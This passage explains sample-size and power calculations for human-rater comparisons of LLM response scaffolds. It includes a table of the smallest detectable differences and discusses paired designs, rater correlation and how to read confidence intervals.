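The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of size δ in 80% of cases. For a difference of 0.2 on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392. Shi and colleagues calculated that they needed 64 people per condition to detect a difference of 0.5, close to the formula's result. Detecting a difference of 0.2 instead of 0.5 takes about six times as many ratings.

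The same formula gives the smallest difference that a study of a given size can reliably detect.

| Independent ratings per version | Smallest difference detected with 80% power (in standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 |
| 30 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.40 |
| 392 | 0.20 |

Many of the human comparisons of scaffolds are near the top of this table. Zhan and colleagues' psychologists rated seven or eight replies per method, and Gu and colleagues' interns apparently rated about ten. With 30 ratings per version, a study would detect a real difference of 0.2 only about 12% of the time. The observed difference would have to exceed 0.5 to be significant, so a study of this size that found the effect would overstate it by a factor of at least 2.5. This is a reason to distrust small studies that report large gains, as well as those that find none.

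Researchers can reduce the number of ratings they need by having the same people rate both versions' replies to the same messages. If the paired ratings correlate at 0.5, about 196 pairs are enough. But several ratings of one reply aren't independent, because the raters partly repeat the same information. If three people rate each reply and their ratings correlate at 0.27, similar to the psychiatrists' agreement, a study without pairing would need about 600 ratings of each version, from about 200 replies.

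When a scaffold raises an automatic score but human raters see no gain, the confidence interval helps in interpreting the result. An interval from −0.05 to +0.05 would be good evidence that the scaffold has little or no effect on the quality people rated, while one from −0.4 to +0.6 would mean only that the test was too imprecise to show whether there was an effect. In either case, the scaffold may have changed something the raters weren't asked about. For example, if it stopped the model from giving a bereaved user three suggestions, the user might feel more heard, but raters asked whether the reply was "helpful" might see no improvement or even prefer the list.
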